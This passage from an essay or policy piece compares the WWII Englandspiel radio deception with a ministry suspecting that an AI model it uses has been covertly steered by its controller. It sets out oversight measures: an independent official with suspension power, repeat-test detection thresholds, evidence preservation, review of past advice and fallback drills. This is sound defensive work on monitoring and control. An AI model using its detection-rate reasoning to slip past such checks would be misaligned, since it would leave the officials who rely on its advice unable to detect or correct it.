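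Another sign was that none of the agents came back to England as planned. Whenever London asked for one, the Germans invented an excuse, such as a death in a gunfight. The Royal Air Force also lost more than 10 percent of its aircraft on these flights, compared with a normal 1 to 3 percent. The Germans faked successes too. In August 1942 they staged an attack on a radio station with blank ammunition, and the next day Dutch newspapers reported that a real attack had failed. Blizard then told Lauwers that the supposed leader of the attack, who was in fact a prisoner, had won a British medal.

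Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, responded better to the same sign. It broke off contact with one captured operator in early 1942 and another that October because their checks were missing. A CIA file on the German officers' memoirs mentions one officer's account of trying and failing to get London to answer the earlier operator.

At SOE, the Dutch section both ran the operation and judged the warnings about it. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said he had reported his suspicions in January 1943 and that nobody acted on them for months. Two outsiders eventually limited the damage because each controlled something the section needed. Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, who supplied the Dutch recruits, refused to provide more from late May 1943, and the air force suspended its flights.

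That August, two of the captured agents escaped and set out for London to report the truth. Giskes used one of his radio links to falsely tell London that they had become German spies. SOE arrested them when they arrived in February 1944, and they were in prison until June. A ministry could make the same mistake by asking a suspect model to assess the evidence against itself.

The Germans ended the game on April 1, 1944, with a mocking message to London. The Dutch historian Loe de Jong put the dead at 130. Investigators have found no evidence for some writers' claim that Britain sacrificed the agents deliberately. Hugh Van Der Mandele, a Dutch economist who has written on the case, suggests that psychologists would call the failure to notice the warning signs "tunnel vision" and notes that other SOE sections missed similar signs.

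### Giving the alarm an owner

A ministry has less evidence of compromise to work with than SOE did, because no AI model comes with a security check that reveals who controls it. The warning signs will be small changes in test results or a few errors in the same direction, and each will have a plausible innocent explanation. The ministry should therefore decide in advance which results would make it suspend the model.

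One named official should receive the test results and the error log and be able to suspend the model without asking anyone. This official should not work for the department that bought the model or depend on the model for their own results. A different senior official should have to approve the model's return to use, so that the first can't restore it under pressure from colleagues who want it back.

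A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. If the ministry instead repeats a failed test with fresh questions and suspends the model only if it fails again, a false suspension would occur about once in eight years. But if each test has an 80 percent chance of catching real steering, requiring two failures would lower that chance to 64 percent. A reasonable middle course is to stop using the model on the affected subject after the first failure and on everything sensitive after the second.

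### What to do on suspicion

The ministry should first save the evidence: the logs, the test results and, if it runs the model itself, a copy of the weights and the surrounding software. It should not tell the host at once, because a hostile host could remove the steering before anyone had studied it. Officials can keep sending the model routine questions so that a sudden silence doesn't reveal their suspicion, as long as nobody relies on the answers.

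The ministry then has to review past decisions, starting with those that could still do harm. A decision that keeps troops at the border should be reviewed before a closed trade file. Suppose the log contains 4,000 pieces of advice, of which 300 concern disputes that matter to the controller, and 60 of those led to decisions still in force. If each review takes four hours, one person can review those 60 in about six weeks. Reviewers also need to look for advice that people copied into later briefings or used to train the ministry's own models.

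People who did not approve the original decision should repeat the analysis from the patrol reports and treaty texts, without the model's summaries. They may find the decision was right, because a steered model can still give good advice. Reversing every decision it informed could do more harm than the steering did.

The ministry will need a substitute in the meantime. An earlier version of the same model is enough if an update caused the problem, but not if the steering was there from the start. A model with a different controller and origin is safer, if the ministry has already tested it. Wei and Shu also want the state to specify how work will continue when no approved model is available. For the border desk, that could mean two more analysts, a human translator on call and the standing plan to send 60 soldiers.

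Such a plan needs practice. Every few months, the ministry could switch off the model for a day without notice and record which work stops, how long the rest takes and whether the quality falls. These rehearsals would prepare the ministry for a sudden loss of access like the one in June 2026. They would also give officials practice in making their own judgments, which the ministry could later compare with the model's advice.

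Rehearsal also makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Let H be the harm the ministry would avoid by stopping a steered model for a month, and C the loss from doing without any model for that month. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance of steering is greater than C/H. If H is 100 and an unprepared ministry would lose 40, the official in charge should wait until the chance exceeds 40 percent. If practice and a tested substitute reduce the loss to 5, the threshold falls to 5 percent.
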